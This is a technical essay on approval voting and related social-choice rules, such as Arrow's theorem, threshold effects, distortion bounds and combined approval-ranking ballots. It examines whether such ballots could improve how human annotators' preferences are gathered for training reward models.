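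Under the same assumption, Peters points out, approval voting and Borda elect the same winners. This matters for reward models, because the Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by Borda score. Suppose $n$ annotators compare responses, and choose at random when they are indifferent. Then

$$P(y\succ z)=\frac12+\frac{s(y)-s(z)}{2n}.$$

Averaged over rivals, a response's Borda score increases linearly with $s(y)$, whatever the mix of rivals. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response, standard training would therefore rank the responses in the same order as an approval count, even if the list were full of near-copies. Approval ballots would thus not improve the ranking in the case where the theory of approval voting is strongest. They might still require less annotation, since they record the good responses directly, whereas comparisons between two good responses give only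 random results.

### How approval voting escapes Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that rules for combining rankings of three or more alternatives face a conflict. He asked for a rule that

- works for every possible set of individual rankings,
- always produces a complete and transitive collective ranking,
- ranks $x$ above $y$ if everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, and
- ranks $x$ against $y$ using only the individuals' preferences between those two.

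The last condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

Approval voting with dichotomous preferences gives up only the first condition, unrestricted domain. The collective ranking is complete and transitive because it orders responses by score. The difference between two responses' scores is their majority margin, which depends only on preferences between those two responses. Maniquet and Mongin (2014) also prove in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem* that, on this restricted domain, approval voting is the only rule that is anonymous, satisfies independence, and respects both unanimous preference and unanimous indifference.

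The impossibility returns if the collective verdict must also divide the responses into two classes. Suppose the winners count as good and everything else as bad, and two annotators judge $x$, $y$ and $z$. If one approves only $x$ and the other only $z$, then $x$ and $z$ are good and $y$ is bad. If the first annotator now approves $z$ as well, $z$ wins alone, and $x$ and $y$ are both bad. The collective preference for $x$ over $y$ has disappeared, although neither annotator changed their view of those two. Maniquet and Mongin prove that no rule with two-class verdicts can satisfy all the properties in their characterization. A developer who reduces each approval score to a label of acceptable or unacceptable therefore faces this impossibility, and can avoid it by keeping the scores.

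Arrow's theorem does not directly apply to approval ballots from annotators whose preferences are finer than approve or disapprove, because their rankings do not determine which responses they approve. But the same rankings can therefore produce different winners.

### One set of rankings, three winners

Of the eleven annotators, five rank the responses A, C, B from best to worst, four rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. A ballot is honest if the annotator never marks a response while leaving one they prefer unmarked. Any of the three responses can win, depending on which honest ballots the annotators cast.

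| Who also marks a second choice | Marks for A | Marks for B | Marks for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 4 | 2 | A |
| Only the two who put C first | 5 | 6 | 2 | B |
| Everyone | 5 | 6 | 11 | C |

Honest ballots can elect any response $x$ outright, unless every annotator prefers the same other response to $x$. If each annotator marks $x$ and everything they like better, then everyone has marked $x$, and a rival can match its score only if every annotator prefers that rival. Annotators who put $x$ last mark the whole list, which has the same effect as abstaining.

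In the first row, approval voting violates the Condorcet criterion, under which a candidate that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote must win. C is such a candidate but comes last, and A wins despite losing to both rivals. Brams and Fishburn later proved that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some set of honest ballots elects it, but other honest ballots may not, as the first row shows.

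Approval voting can also violate the majority criterion, meaning that a majority's first choice can lose. Suppose six annotators prefer A to C but approve both, and five approve only C. C wins by 11 approvals to 6. Some developers would welcome that result, since everyone accepts C.

Approval counting satisfies only a weak form of unanimity. If everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, every honest annotator who marks $z$ also marks $y$, so $z$ cannot outscore $y$. But the two can tie, and the count then doesn't show that everyone prefers $y$.

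### The dispute over indeterminacy

Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, treat this variability as a reason to reject approval voting. Their opening example has fifteen voters with the same three rankings as the eleven annotators, in groups of six, five and four. They prove that whenever there are three or more candidates, some sets of rankings allow honest approval ballots to produce every possible order of finish. The eleven annotators can produce only four of the six orders without ties, but 22 annotators in the same proportions can produce all six.

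Saari and Van Newenhizen show that the problem can occur even when voters agree enough for majority votes to put all the candidates in one clear order, and that it persists under small changes in the mix of voters. It also affects a Borda count that accepts incomplete rankings, because voters can choose how many candidates to rank. They write that a voter can manipulate such a system without misrepresenting any preference: "the system itself provides the manipulative tools!"

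Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, reply that indeterminacy is a virtue. They argue that collective choices are better because voters can consider how strongly they feel about the candidates when deciding whom to mark. In a rejoinder, *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?* (1988), Saari and Van Newenhizen argue that small changes in voters' decisions can change the outcome and that small maverick groups could determine it. They suggest renaming the method the "Unsophisticated Voter System".

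The two sides disagree about what determines a voter's threshold. Suppose two panels have identical rankings, but A's supporters on the first panel find C nearly as good as A, while those on the second find C useless. C could then reasonably win on the first panel and not on the second. A rule that used only the rankings would have to give both panels the same result. But if the thresholds differ only because one developer told annotators to mark "acceptable" responses and another told them to mark "good" ones, the change of winner reflects the instructions.

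An example in a review of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* isolates this effect. Five voters grade two candidates:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | good | good |
| B | poor | acceptable | good | good | very good |

A wins by five to four if approval means "at least acceptable", but B wins by three to two if it means "at least good", even though no voter has changed their opinion of either candidate. The reviewer concludes that approval voting gives arbitrary outcomes, which is too strong if everyone shares the same clear standard. But then the developer's choice of standard helps decide the winner, and should be as deliberate as the choice of voting rule.

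Although A, B and C can each win, C is the most likely winner if each of the eleven annotators flips a coin to decide whether to mark one response or two. C then wins outright 68% of the time, B 6% and A 2%, with ties in the remaining 23%. This result depends on the coin flips being independent, which makes differences in generosity partly cancel out. A strict or lenient instruction shifts every annotator's threshold in the same direction, and a larger panel does not correct for that.

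Scores can also change a good deal without changing the winner. Brams and Fishburn report two estimates of how approval voting would have gone in the 1968 US presidential election, both from one survey in which people rated how warmly they felt about the candidates. In the first, Richard Nixon gets 69.8%, Hubert Humphrey 60.8% and George Wallace 21.3%. The second assumes that voters treat Nixon and Humphrey as the only serious contenders and approve just one of them. Nixon then gets 53.4% and Humphrey 46.6%, while Wallace stays at 21.3%. Nixon wins either way, but a developer who used approval shares as rewards would train on quite different numbers.

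### Moving the threshold on purpose

Annotators who care about the result can also choose their thresholds strategically. If all eleven mark only their favorites, A leads. The two who put C first prefer B to A, so they also mark B, which then wins six to five. The five who put A first like B least, so they add C, which wins with seven marks. No group can then get a result it likes better by changing only its own ballots. Every ballot in this example is honest, and the annotators end up electing C, the Condorcet winner, but strategic voting is not guaranteed to produce that result.

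A voter with three levels of preference never needs to mark a worse candidate while skipping a better one, but with four levels, doing so can help. Brams and Fishburn imagine a voter who ranks four candidates $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ from best to worst, while everyone else marks either $a$ and $b$ or $c$ and $d$. The voter does not know which pair will lead, but expects it to lead by more than one vote. The best ballot is then $a$ and $c$. If the first pair leads, $a$ beats $b$ by the voter's single mark, and if the second leads, $c$ beats $d$ in the same way. A prompt with two versions of each of two answers could put an annotator in the same position.

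In *Susceptibility to manipulation*, Saari calculates that with three candidates, approval voting is more open than the Borda count to manipulation by small groups. But in simulated elections by Lehtinen (2008), approval voting usually chose the candidate with the highest total utility, whether or not the voters behaved strategically.

How far this applies to annotation depends on the annotators. Paid contractors usually have little stake in which response wins, and developers can design pay to reward honest marking. Members of a public panel on closing a city center to cars might well coordinate. Conitzer and colleagues describe how an evaluator could exaggerate on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who thinks a response deserves a 3, and expects two others to each give it a 6, can report 0 and lower the average from 5 to 4. On an approval ballot, that person can only withhold one approval from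 the response.

### When the other responses affect the marks

In theory, approval voting handles near-copies well. Peters's condition is that voters approve the copy exactly when they approve the original. A copy of a winner then ties with it, and neither copying nor deleting a losing response changes the winners. These results hold because a response's score counts only its own approvals, but they assume that those approvals stay the same when the list of responses changes.

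They do with dichotomous preferences, because the line between good and bad is part of the preference. An annotator with finer preferences may compare each response with the others on the screen. Suppose the eleven annotators value the responses on a scale from 0 to 10 and approve those they value above the average of the responses shown. The developer then adds A2, which every annotator values the same as A.

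| Annotators | Value of A, B, C | Average without A2 | Marks without A2 | Average with A2 | Marks with A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 10, 0, 6 | 5.3 | A, C | 6.5 | A, A2 |
| Four | 0, 10, 3 | 4.3 | B | 3.25 | B |
| Two | 0, 6, 10 | 5.3 | B, C | 4 | B, C |

Without A2, C wins with seven marks against six for B and five for A. With A2 on the list, C no longer looks better than average to the five who prefer A, so it drops to two marks and B wins with six. Adding A2 helped A under Borda, but here it makes B win, the response A's supporters like least, even though nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed.

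Strategic annotators can cause the same problem even if their standards are fixed. The five who added C in the earlier example did so only to stop B, so they would have had no reason to mark C if B had not been on the list.

Annotators often see different samples of responses. If their thresholds for approval shift with the sample, an approval given among weak responses does not mean the same as one given among strong responses, and a response's total would partly depend on which others it was shown with. Asking annotators to judge each response against a fixed written standard might reduce this problem, but only if they apply the standard the same way whichever other responses they see.

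## What an approval reveals about strength of preference

An approval ballot doesn't show why an annotator marked a response. The five annotators who prefer A may mark C because they like it almost as much, or because they approve nearly everything. To separate these cases, suppose annotator $i$ gets utility $u_i(y)$, between 0 and 1, from response $y$ and marks every response whose utility reaches a threshold $\tau_i$. What we can infer about utility from an approval score then depends on how thresholds vary across annotators.

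### From utility to mark

If all $n$ annotators have the same threshold $\tau$, then

$$\frac{s(y)}{n}=\text{the share of annotators with } u_i(y)\ge\tau.$$

A response's approval score is the number of annotators who value it above a threshold, regardless of how far above. If the threshold is 0.5, an annotator who values the response at 0.51 and one who values it at 1.0 each add one approval.

Now suppose instead that each threshold is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and independent of the annotator's utilities. Someone who values a response at 0.7 approves it whenever the threshold is 0.7 or lower, which happens 70% of the time. In general,

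$$\Pr\big(\tau_i\le u_i(y)\big)=u_i(y),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{s(y)}{n}\right]=\frac1n\sum_i u_i(y).$$

The expected approval share is the mean utility, although no annotator has reported a number.

For any other distribution of thresholds, $F(u_i(y))$ replaces $u_i(y)$ in the sum, where $F(u)$ is the share of thresholds at or below $u$. $F$ is a straight line if thresholds are uniform, a single step if they are all the same, and an S-shaped curve if they cluster around a middle value. Win rates in pairwise comparisons misrepresent average utility because they also follow an S-shaped curve, so approvals with clustered thresholds misrepresent it in a similar way.

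### Two responses that tie

Suppose response Y gives every annotator a utility of 0.6, while response Z gives half of them 1.0 and the other half 0.3. Y might be a general explanation that everyone can use, and Z a technical one that suits specialists but is hard for everyone else to follow. If annotators always choose the response they value more, half choose Y and half choose Z. Comparisons therefore show a tie, although Z has the higher mean utility (0.65, versus 0.60 for Y).

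| Annotators' thresholds | Approve Y | Approve Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.2 | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| All at 0.5 | 100% | 50% | Y |
| All at 0.7 | 0% | 50% | Z |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 75% | 50% | Y |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 60% | 65% | Z |

Approvals can break the tie, so they carry information that comparisons lack. But the same utilities can make either response win, depending on where annotators set their approval thresholds. A developer who wants an answer that is adequate for everyone has good reason to choose Y, and one who wants the highest total utility should choose Z. The approval score supports either choice only if the developer knows roughly where the thresholds were.

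Thresholds matter even more in the earlier example, where only a fifth of annotators value the special response. Its average utility is 0.2, but it ties in comparisons with ordinary responses that average 0.08. If annotators' thresholds were uniformly random, the special response would get 20% approval and each ordinary one would get 8%. If all annotators used a threshold of 0.05, the special response would still get 20%, but each ordinary one would get 80%, because four fifths of the annotators value it at 0.1.

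Random thresholds also add noise. In the example of Y and Z, Z's expected lead of five points reaches twice its standard error with about 560 randomly chosen annotators. If annotators could report their utilities exactly, about 200 would be enough.

### Strict and lenient annotators

When annotators choose their own thresholds, those thresholds need not be uniform or independent of utility. Suppose a lenient half of the panel has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and a strict half has thresholds spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, so the panel's thresholds evenly cover the full range. Y gets 60% approval either way, but Z gets 80% if the people who love it are the strict half and 50% if they are the lenient half. A developer who saw only the overall spread of thresholds would not know which case applied.

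An annotator affects the gap in approvals between two responses only if their threshold lies between the two utilities. Lenient annotators therefore help separate bad responses from passable ones, and strict annotators help separate passable ones from excellent ones. When a capable model produces a list of mostly good responses, the lenient annotators approve them all, and the strict ones decide which response wins.

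Even if we knew every annotator's threshold, we would still have the problem of comparing utilities between people. Most of the theory assumes that each voter's utilities for the whole list add up to 1 (the unit-sum assumption). If we rescale the example this way, those who love Z value Y at 0.375 and Z at 0.625, and the others value Y at 0.667 and Z at 0.333. Mean utility becomes 0.52 for Y and 0.48 for Z, so Y replaces Z as the better response, even though each annotator still ranks the two the same way and values them in the same ratio.

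In *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018) justify unit-sum utilities on the premise that all voters have equal weight. This premise is a moral choice about how much each person's stake should count, which ballots cannot confirm. In *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, Rey and Maly (2023) warn that any satisfaction score computed from ballots is at most a proxy for utility, and they urge researchers to state what they assume about how voters arrive at their ballots.

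### Making thresholds comparable

A developer could give all annotators a written standard, such as "approve an answer if you would send it to a customer unedited". If everyone applies it the same way, the approval score is the share of annotators who find the response good enough. That share is what the developer needs for the prompt about a chemical reaction, where the standard would be correctness, but for the prompt about closing a city center to cars, it doesn't show whether most annotators love a response or merely accept it. The developer could recover some of this information by randomly assigning annotators to standards such as "usable", "good" and "excellent", though the words wouldn't show how far apart these levels are.

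The developer can replace the written standard with an example, called an anchor response, and have annotators approve every response at least as good as the anchor. This requires no numerical scale, but each mark is then a comparison, which doesn't show how much better the response is than the anchor. If the developer draws anchors at random from the candidate list, a response's expected approval share is essentially its Borda score, which standard reward-model training already recovers.

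The approval threshold could instead be set relative to each annotator's favorite response. *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023) studies such thresholds for voters whose dissatisfaction with a candidate is measured as a distance, and argues that they are easier to apply because voters don't need to supply absolute numbers. Annotators might approve every response worth at least 55% as much to them as the best one shown. Those who love Z would then approve both Z and Y, while the others would approve only Y, so Y would win. These approvals reflect strength of preference, but only relative to the favorite, so an annotator who finds every response useless still has to approve one.

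Bhaskar and colleagues give each voter an independent random threshold, so the uniform case holds by design. But a threshold of 0.37 is hard to explain to an annotator. In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues suggest asking voters to imagine dividing 1,000 points among the alternatives and to select all those that would receive at least 100. With nine responses, an annotator would have to divide the points mentally before marking anything, which removes much of the simplicity that makes approval ballots attractive.

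Two experiments tested assigned thresholds on people, though not on annotators of language models. In *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, more than 1,200 online participants chose items to take to a desert island. Some selected every item to which they would give at least 10 of 100 points, and others picked up to five of ten items. The researchers judged the choices by utilities other participants reported. The pick-five ballots led to sets within 0.5% of the highest possible total utility, and assigned thresholds did not show the advantage theory predicted.

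Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) point out in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* that the desert-island task may have had an obvious best answer. In their larger study, about 1,800 people voted on realistic city projects. Participants with an assigned threshold took longer than those who picked a fixed number of projects, and felt that their ballots expressed their preferences less well. The researchers attribute some of the difficulty to every voter having to use the same scale. Neither experiment gave each participant an independent random threshold, so neither tested the version with the strongest theoretical support.

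Asking for a fixed number of approvals, called $k$-approval, prevents a generous annotator from casting more marks than a strict one. But the ballot then depends only on the annotator's ranking. If each annotator marks one of Y and Z, the tie returns. Annotators also cannot report that no response is acceptable, and near-copies of one response can take marks from other responses. Suppose each of the eleven annotators marks two of A, B and C, giving C eleven marks, B six and A five. If we add A2, a near-copy that everyone ranks just below A, the five who prefer A mark A and A2. C then drops to six marks and ties with B.

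The last remedy is to correct each annotator's data afterwards. Whitfill and Slocum did this with numerical judgments instead of approvals. They asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one model response with another, collected more than 25,000 judgments, and divided each labeler's values by that labeler's standard deviation. On the resulting scale, replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures was worth 6.34, while replacing a rather chatty definition of "nuclear family" with a more formal one was worth 0.13.

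This correction works only if each annotator has judged many varied prompts. With only Y and Z, dividing by the standard deviation would give every annotator's preference the same strength and bring back the tie. For approvals, the analogous correction is to estimate each annotator's leniency from their usual approval rate, for instance as an offset in the reward model. But someone who approves 90% of responses may be lenient or may benefit more from them, and the marks look the same in both cases. A correction also can't recover differences that the annotator never recorded, such as which response they thought was best when they approved all four responses to a prompt.

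Whitfill and Slocum's labelers reported that stating a price took only 6–10% longer than making a comparison. The prices also contained information that the comparisons missed, since rewards trained on them predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than rewards trained on comparisons alone. A developer who mainly wants to know how strongly people feel could therefore ask them directly. To be the better choice for this purpose, approval ballots would have to be cheaper or more reliable than such questions, and the budgeting experiments don't compare the two in annotation. Whitfill and Slocum also treat their labelers' answers as evidence about one set of preferences, the developer's, so their method doesn't show how to weigh people who disagree.

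### What approval ballots can guarantee

Voting theorists also compare types of ballot by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable utility to the utility achieved. The results below concern elections and city budgets, and assume that each voter's utilities sum to one and that voters apply their thresholds without error.

Benadè and colleagues studied participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which projects a city should fund. They prove that with one fixed threshold for everyone, distortion grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of alternatives. Their argument is easy to follow with 100 alternatives and one winner:

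- If the threshold is 0.1 or lower, all voters might approve the same six alternatives, one worth 0.5 to everyone and five worth 0.1. The ballots give no hint which one is best. A random choice among the six achieves an average utility of about 0.17, a third of what was possible.
- If the threshold is above 0.1, one alternative might be worth 0.1 to everyone and the rest about 0.009 each. Every ballot is blank, and a random choice achieves a tenth of what was possible.

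Rankings do no worse by this measure. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) proves that rankings can achieve distortion of order $\sqrt m$ for a single winner. So approval ballots with one fixed threshold have no general advantage over rankings in the worst case, even though they can break ties like the one between Y and Z.

Choosing the common threshold at random reduces distortion. For a single winner, Benadè and colleagues draw it from $1/m, 2/m, 4/m$ and so on, and elect the alternative with the most approvals. Distortion then grows only with $\log m$, because there are about $\log m$ levels and at least one accounts for a good part of the best alternative's utility. When projects have different costs, their bound is of order $\log^2 m$. *Submodular Participatory Budgeting* (2024) lowers the distortion for additive utilities and extends the approach to projects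 whose value depends on what else the city funds. But Benadè and colleagues prove that distortion is at least of order $\log m/\log\log m$ for any rule that draws one random threshold for the whole electorate.

Bhaskar and colleagues get past that limit by giving each voter a different random threshold. Since approval shares then estimate mean utilities, distortion approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Their theorem states that with probability at least $1-1/n$, the chosen set achieves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best total, where

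$$\delta=m^2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2mn)}{n}}.$$

For four responses, the theorem guarantees 90% of the best total only with about 800,000 voters. The formula also covers choosing several alternatives at once. For a single winner, a similar calculation uses a factor of $m$ instead of $m^2$, which reduces the number to about 40,000. Smaller panels may do well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

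In another version, each voter sees just one alternative and one random threshold, and answers yes or no. Distortion still approaches 1. By contrast, Gölz and colleagues prove that one comparison per annotator leaves distortion above a fixed level however many annotators take part, though their model also allows for random errors and does not require utilities to add up to 1. Even so, a single yes-or-no answer can reveal strength of preference if the developer controls the threshold, so the extra information in approvals does not come only from collecting several judgments from each person.

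*The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) returns to thresholds that all voters share, but allows several of them. Voters sort the alternatives into grades, such as "excellent", "good", "usable" and "unusable". The rule credits each alternative with the lowest utility its grade allows, then chooses the slate (a fixed-size set of alternatives) with the highest total. With $t$ well-spaced thresholds, distortion is at most $2(2m)^{1/t}$. A randomized version runs this rule half the time and otherwise picks a random slate, which lowers the bound to $2m^{1/(t+1)}$, or to $2m/k$ for a slate of size $k$ if that is smaller. The bounds hold whether voters benefit from every member of the slate or only from their favorite.

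For choosing one response out of nine, the bounds are as follows.

| Thresholds | Grades | Deterministic rule | Randomized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

Choosing a response at random, without any ballots, has a distortion of at most 9. An ordinary approval ballot with a deterministic count therefore has a weaker guarantee than random choice, though it would surely do better in most real cases. Adding a second threshold improves the deterministic guarantee more than fourfold. Latifian and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for slates of any fixed size, so no other way of counting can make distortion grow more slowly with the number of alternatives.

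The analysis also supports lenient standards. With one threshold and nine responses, the deterministic rule sets the threshold at 1/18 of the total utility, half of an equal share. If the threshold is above 1/8, a deterministic rule's distortion is unbounded, because every ballot may be blank. A developer who asked annotators to approve only outstanding responses would run the same risk.

### Which assumptions an annotation task could meet

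Annotators can read every response on a short list, as OpenAI's contractors did with lists of four to nine. If that takes too long, the developer could use Bhaskar and colleagues' version, in which each person judges one response. Developers can also assign thresholds at random, which is easier in paid annotation than in a public election. The method relies on honest marking, and developers can more reasonably expect this from paid contractors than from voters.

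Unit-sum utilities fit annotation less well. Dividing a fixed number of points makes every judgment depend on the rest of the list. Suppose an annotator gives A 60% of the points and B 40%, and marks both because the threshold is 30%. Adding A2, an equally good copy of A, changes the shares to 37.5% for A, 37.5% for A2 and 25% for B, so B falls below the threshold and loses its mark. Each prompt also gets the same total, so a choice between two harmless styles counts as much as a choice between safe and dangerous medical advice. A fixed scale for all prompts would avoid both problems, but the developer would again have to decide how to compare one annotator's scale with another's.

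Having enough annotators is the hardest condition to meet. Random thresholds give accurate averages only with hundreds or thousands of judgments on each response, but annotation projects often collect one or a few. A reward model could pool judgments on similar responses to different prompts, but its average would then depend on which responses it treats as similar. The theorems also cover only the responses and people in the vote, whereas a reward model, as Halpern and colleagues stress, must generalize to new prompts and to people outside the panel.

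## Ballots that combine approval with ranking

On a combined ballot, such as A✓ C✓ B, the ranking puts the acceptable responses in order, and the approval marks show whether even the best response is good enough. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, propose two election rules that use both approvals and rankings. All the rules below assume that annotators mark responses honestly.

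### Three ways to count

Preference approval voting needs a full ranking and a set of marks from each annotator. The count has two steps:

1. Find the responses that more than half the annotators approve. If there is only one, or none, the response with the most approvals wins.
2. If there are several, set the other responses aside and turn to the rankings. A response that beats each of the remaining ones in a majority vote wins. If majority preferences form a cycle, the most approved response in the cycle wins.

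In fallback voting, annotators rank only the responses they approve. The developer first counts top choices, and a response wins if more than half the annotators ranked it first. Otherwise the developer adds second choices, then third choices, and so on, stopping as soon as any response has a majority. If several reach a majority at the same step, the one with the most support wins. If no response has a majority after all the rankings are counted, the one with the most approvals wins.

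Approval voting with a runoff uses approvals to pick two finalists and a majority vote to choose between them. *Approval with Runoff* (Delemazure, Lang and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a family of rules, because there are several reasonable ways to pick the finalists. The simplest is to take the two responses with the most approvals.

The eleven annotators' three sets of honest marks give these winners:

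| Who also marks a second choice | Approval count | Preference approval voting | Fallback voting | Runoff between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | A | A | B |
| Only the two who put C first | B | B | B | B |
| Everyone | C | C | C | C |

Both of Brams and Sanver's rules give the same winners as a plain approval count. In the first row no response reaches six approvals, and in the second only B does, so preference approval voting does not use the rankings. In the third row B has six approvals and C has eleven, and C wins because seven of those eleven annotators prefer it to B. The annotators' thresholds therefore still decide the winner when rankings are added.

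The runoff removes part of this dependence. A cannot win under any set of marks, because six of the eleven prefer B to A and six prefer C to A. But the thresholds still determine whether C reaches the final.

Annotators can still gain by moving their thresholds. In the second row, the five who rank A first can stop B from winning under all three rules by also approving C.

The rules differ in how much work they require from annotators. With nine responses, preference approval voting needs a complete ranking and nine yes-or-no decisions from everyone. A runoff needs the nine decisions and one comparison, which the developer could ask for once the finalists are known, even from different people. Fallback voting falls in between, but it omits how annotators rank the responses they reject. In one of Brams and Sanver's examples, the ballots of two voters leave two candidates tied, and the third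 voter approves neither. Preference approval voting elects the one the third voter ranks higher. Fallback voting elects the other, because its ballot does not include that ranking. The omission would matter for prompts on which most responses are bad and some are much worse than others.

### Axioms gained and lost

*On two voting systems that combine approval and preferences* (Kamwa, 2023) compares Brams and Sanver's rules with plain approval voting. The table summarizes the main differences and also includes the runoff.

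| Property | Approval count | Preference approval voting | Fallback voting | Runoff between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority's first choice always wins | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A response that beats every rival by majority always wins | No | No | No | No |
| A response that loses to every rival by majority never wins | No | No | No | Yes |
| An extra mark or a higher rank never hurts a response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
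| A response that wins in two batches wins when the developer pools them | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adding a losing response never changes the winner, if all other marks and rankings stay the same | Yes | No | No | No |

In the earlier example where a majority's first choice lost, six annotators preferred A to C but approved both, and five approved only C. Plain approval elects C, but all three combined rules elect A. The runoff doesn't always elect the majority's favorite, because two other responses may have more approvals and keep it out of the final.

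According to Kamwa, preference approval voting and fallback voting also never elect a response when everyone prefers some other one. Plain approval can tie a response with one that everyone prefers to it. Under these two rules, the rankings break such a tie if a majority approves both responses, but Kamwa's proof does not cover other ties. Suppose each of the eleven annotators approves only a favorite, except that the five who prefer A also approve A2, a near-copy that everyone ranks just below A. A and A2 then tie at five approvals under both rules, although all eleven annotators prefer A to A2. A developer would have to add a rule that uses the rankings to break such ties.

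The loss of consistency is awkward for annotation because developers often collect judgments in batches. Suppose all three annotators in one batch approve both X and Y, and two of them prefer X. X wins under preference approval voting. In a second batch of five, two annotators approve both but prefer Y, one approves only X, and two approve neither but prefer Y. X wins again because only X has majority approval. In the pooled data, six of the eight annotators approve X and five approve Y. Both now have majority approval, so the rankings decide, and Y wins because five of the eight prefer it. Kamwa shows that under either rule, a voter can also sometimes get a better result by not voting.

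Near-copies affect the three rules differently. If annotators always approve both versions or neither, a copy can replace the original as the winner under preference approval voting, but cannot help or hurt any other response. Kamwa's counterexample depends on voters who approve only one of two clones. Fallback voting is more sensitive to copies, because a copy pushes other responses down the ranking. When every annotator approves two responses, C wins with eleven approvals at the second step. If the five who prefer A also approve A2, C drops to third place on their lists and ties with B at six approvals at that step.

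A runoff can fail more badly. If annotators mark only their favorites and the five mark both A and A2, the two versions are the finalists. A then wins, although it loses to both B and C. Delemazure and colleagues consider choosing the pair of finalists, $y$ and $z$, that maximizes

$$s(y)+s(z)-\alpha\,s(yz),$$

where $s(yz)$ is the number of annotators who approve both and $\alpha$ is a penalty for overlapping support. With $\alpha=0$ the finalists are the two most approved responses. With $\alpha=1$, A and A2 together score only 5, while A and B score 9, so the final is between B and one version of A, and B wins. But this version can elect a response when everyone prefers another, and an extra mark can make a response lose. Delemazure and colleagues prove that no runoff rule can fully resist copies and also respect unanimous preferences. Nor can any runoff rule that treats all responses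 alike guarantee both that extra support never hurts and that copies don't matter, even if they exclude lists on which every non-empty ballot approves the same response.

### When a narrow majority overrides broad approval

*Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting* (2014) argues that overwhelming approval for one option should outweigh a slight majority preference for another. Preference approval voting and the runoff can do the opposite, even without copies or batches. Suppose all 100 annotators approve Y, 51 of them also approve X and like it better, and the other 49 find X unacceptable. Under both rules, X wins by 51 to 49.

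In one of Brams and Sanver's examples, all seven voters approve one candidate, but preference approval voting elects another whom only four approve, the fewest of any candidate. Those four rank the winner first, while nobody ranks the universally approved candidate first. Brams and Sanver accept such results, arguing that a candidate whom everyone approves may be bland.

That defense is reasonable for two essays in different styles, but much weaker if 49 annotators reject X because they think it gives a dangerous dose of a medicine. However, a developer can raise the approval threshold above half the annotators. At 90%, only Y would qualify, and rankings would decide only between responses that nearly everyone accepts. If no response qualifies, a developer can collect new ones, whereas an election still has to produce a winner.

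Kamwa estimates how often the rules disagree in large elections with three candidates, assuming that every possible mix of ballots is equally likely. Preference approval voting elects the least approved candidate about 8% of the time. It agrees with the Borda count in 87% of cases and with plain approval voting in only 67%. Fallback voting agrees with the Borda count in 77% of cases and with approval voting in 73%. Since the standard reward-model fit already orders responses by Borda score, adding approval marks and counting them by preference approval voting would often leave the winner unchanged. But the possible mixes of real annotators' ballots are not all equally likely, so the actual rates could be quite different.

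### A guarantee that also needs distances

Some theorists represent annotators and responses as points in a space, and measure an annotator's dissatisfaction with a response as the distance between them. Distortion is then the total distance from the annotators to the chosen response, divided by the smallest such total for any response. If annotators only rank the responses, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, even if the developer also knows the distances between responses.

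*Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* reduces this to $1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41, by adding relative approvals. Each annotator approves every response that is at most $\alpha$ times as far away as their favorite. The rule then chooses

$$w\in\arg\min_x\sum_i\min_{j\in A_i}d(j,x),$$

where $A_i$ is the set that annotator $i$ approves and $d$ is distance. For each candidate response, the developer measures how far it is from the nearest response that each annotator approves, and picks the response with the smallest total.

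The proof compares the winner with the best response, $o$, by bounding the winner's total distance from the annotators. Annotators who approve $o$ contribute at most $\alpha$ times their distance from $o$ to this bound. Annotators who don't approve $o$ have a favorite less than $1/\alpha$ times as far away as $o$, so the triangle inequality limits their contribution to $2+1/\alpha$ times their distance from $o$. Distortion is therefore at most the larger of $\alpha$ and $2+1/\alpha$. This bound is smallest when the two are equal, at $\alpha=1+\sqrt2$.

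Suppose responses A, C and B sit at 0, 5 and 10 on a line. The five annotators who prefer A are at 1, the four who prefer B are at 9, and the two who prefer C are at 6. Each approves only their favorite, so a plain count of approvals elects A. The rule instead elects C, whose summed distance from the approved responses is 45, compared with 50 for A and 60 for B. C also has the smallest total distance from the annotators' actual positions, at 38, compared with 53 for A and 57 for B.

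This rule does not use rankings. Its bound is the best possible for deterministic rules that use only approvals and distances. If the developer also has rankings, the proven lower limit is only 2, so a better rule may exist. With all three kinds of information, $1+\sqrt2$ is known to be optimal only for a different goal, minimizing the distance of the worst-off annotator.

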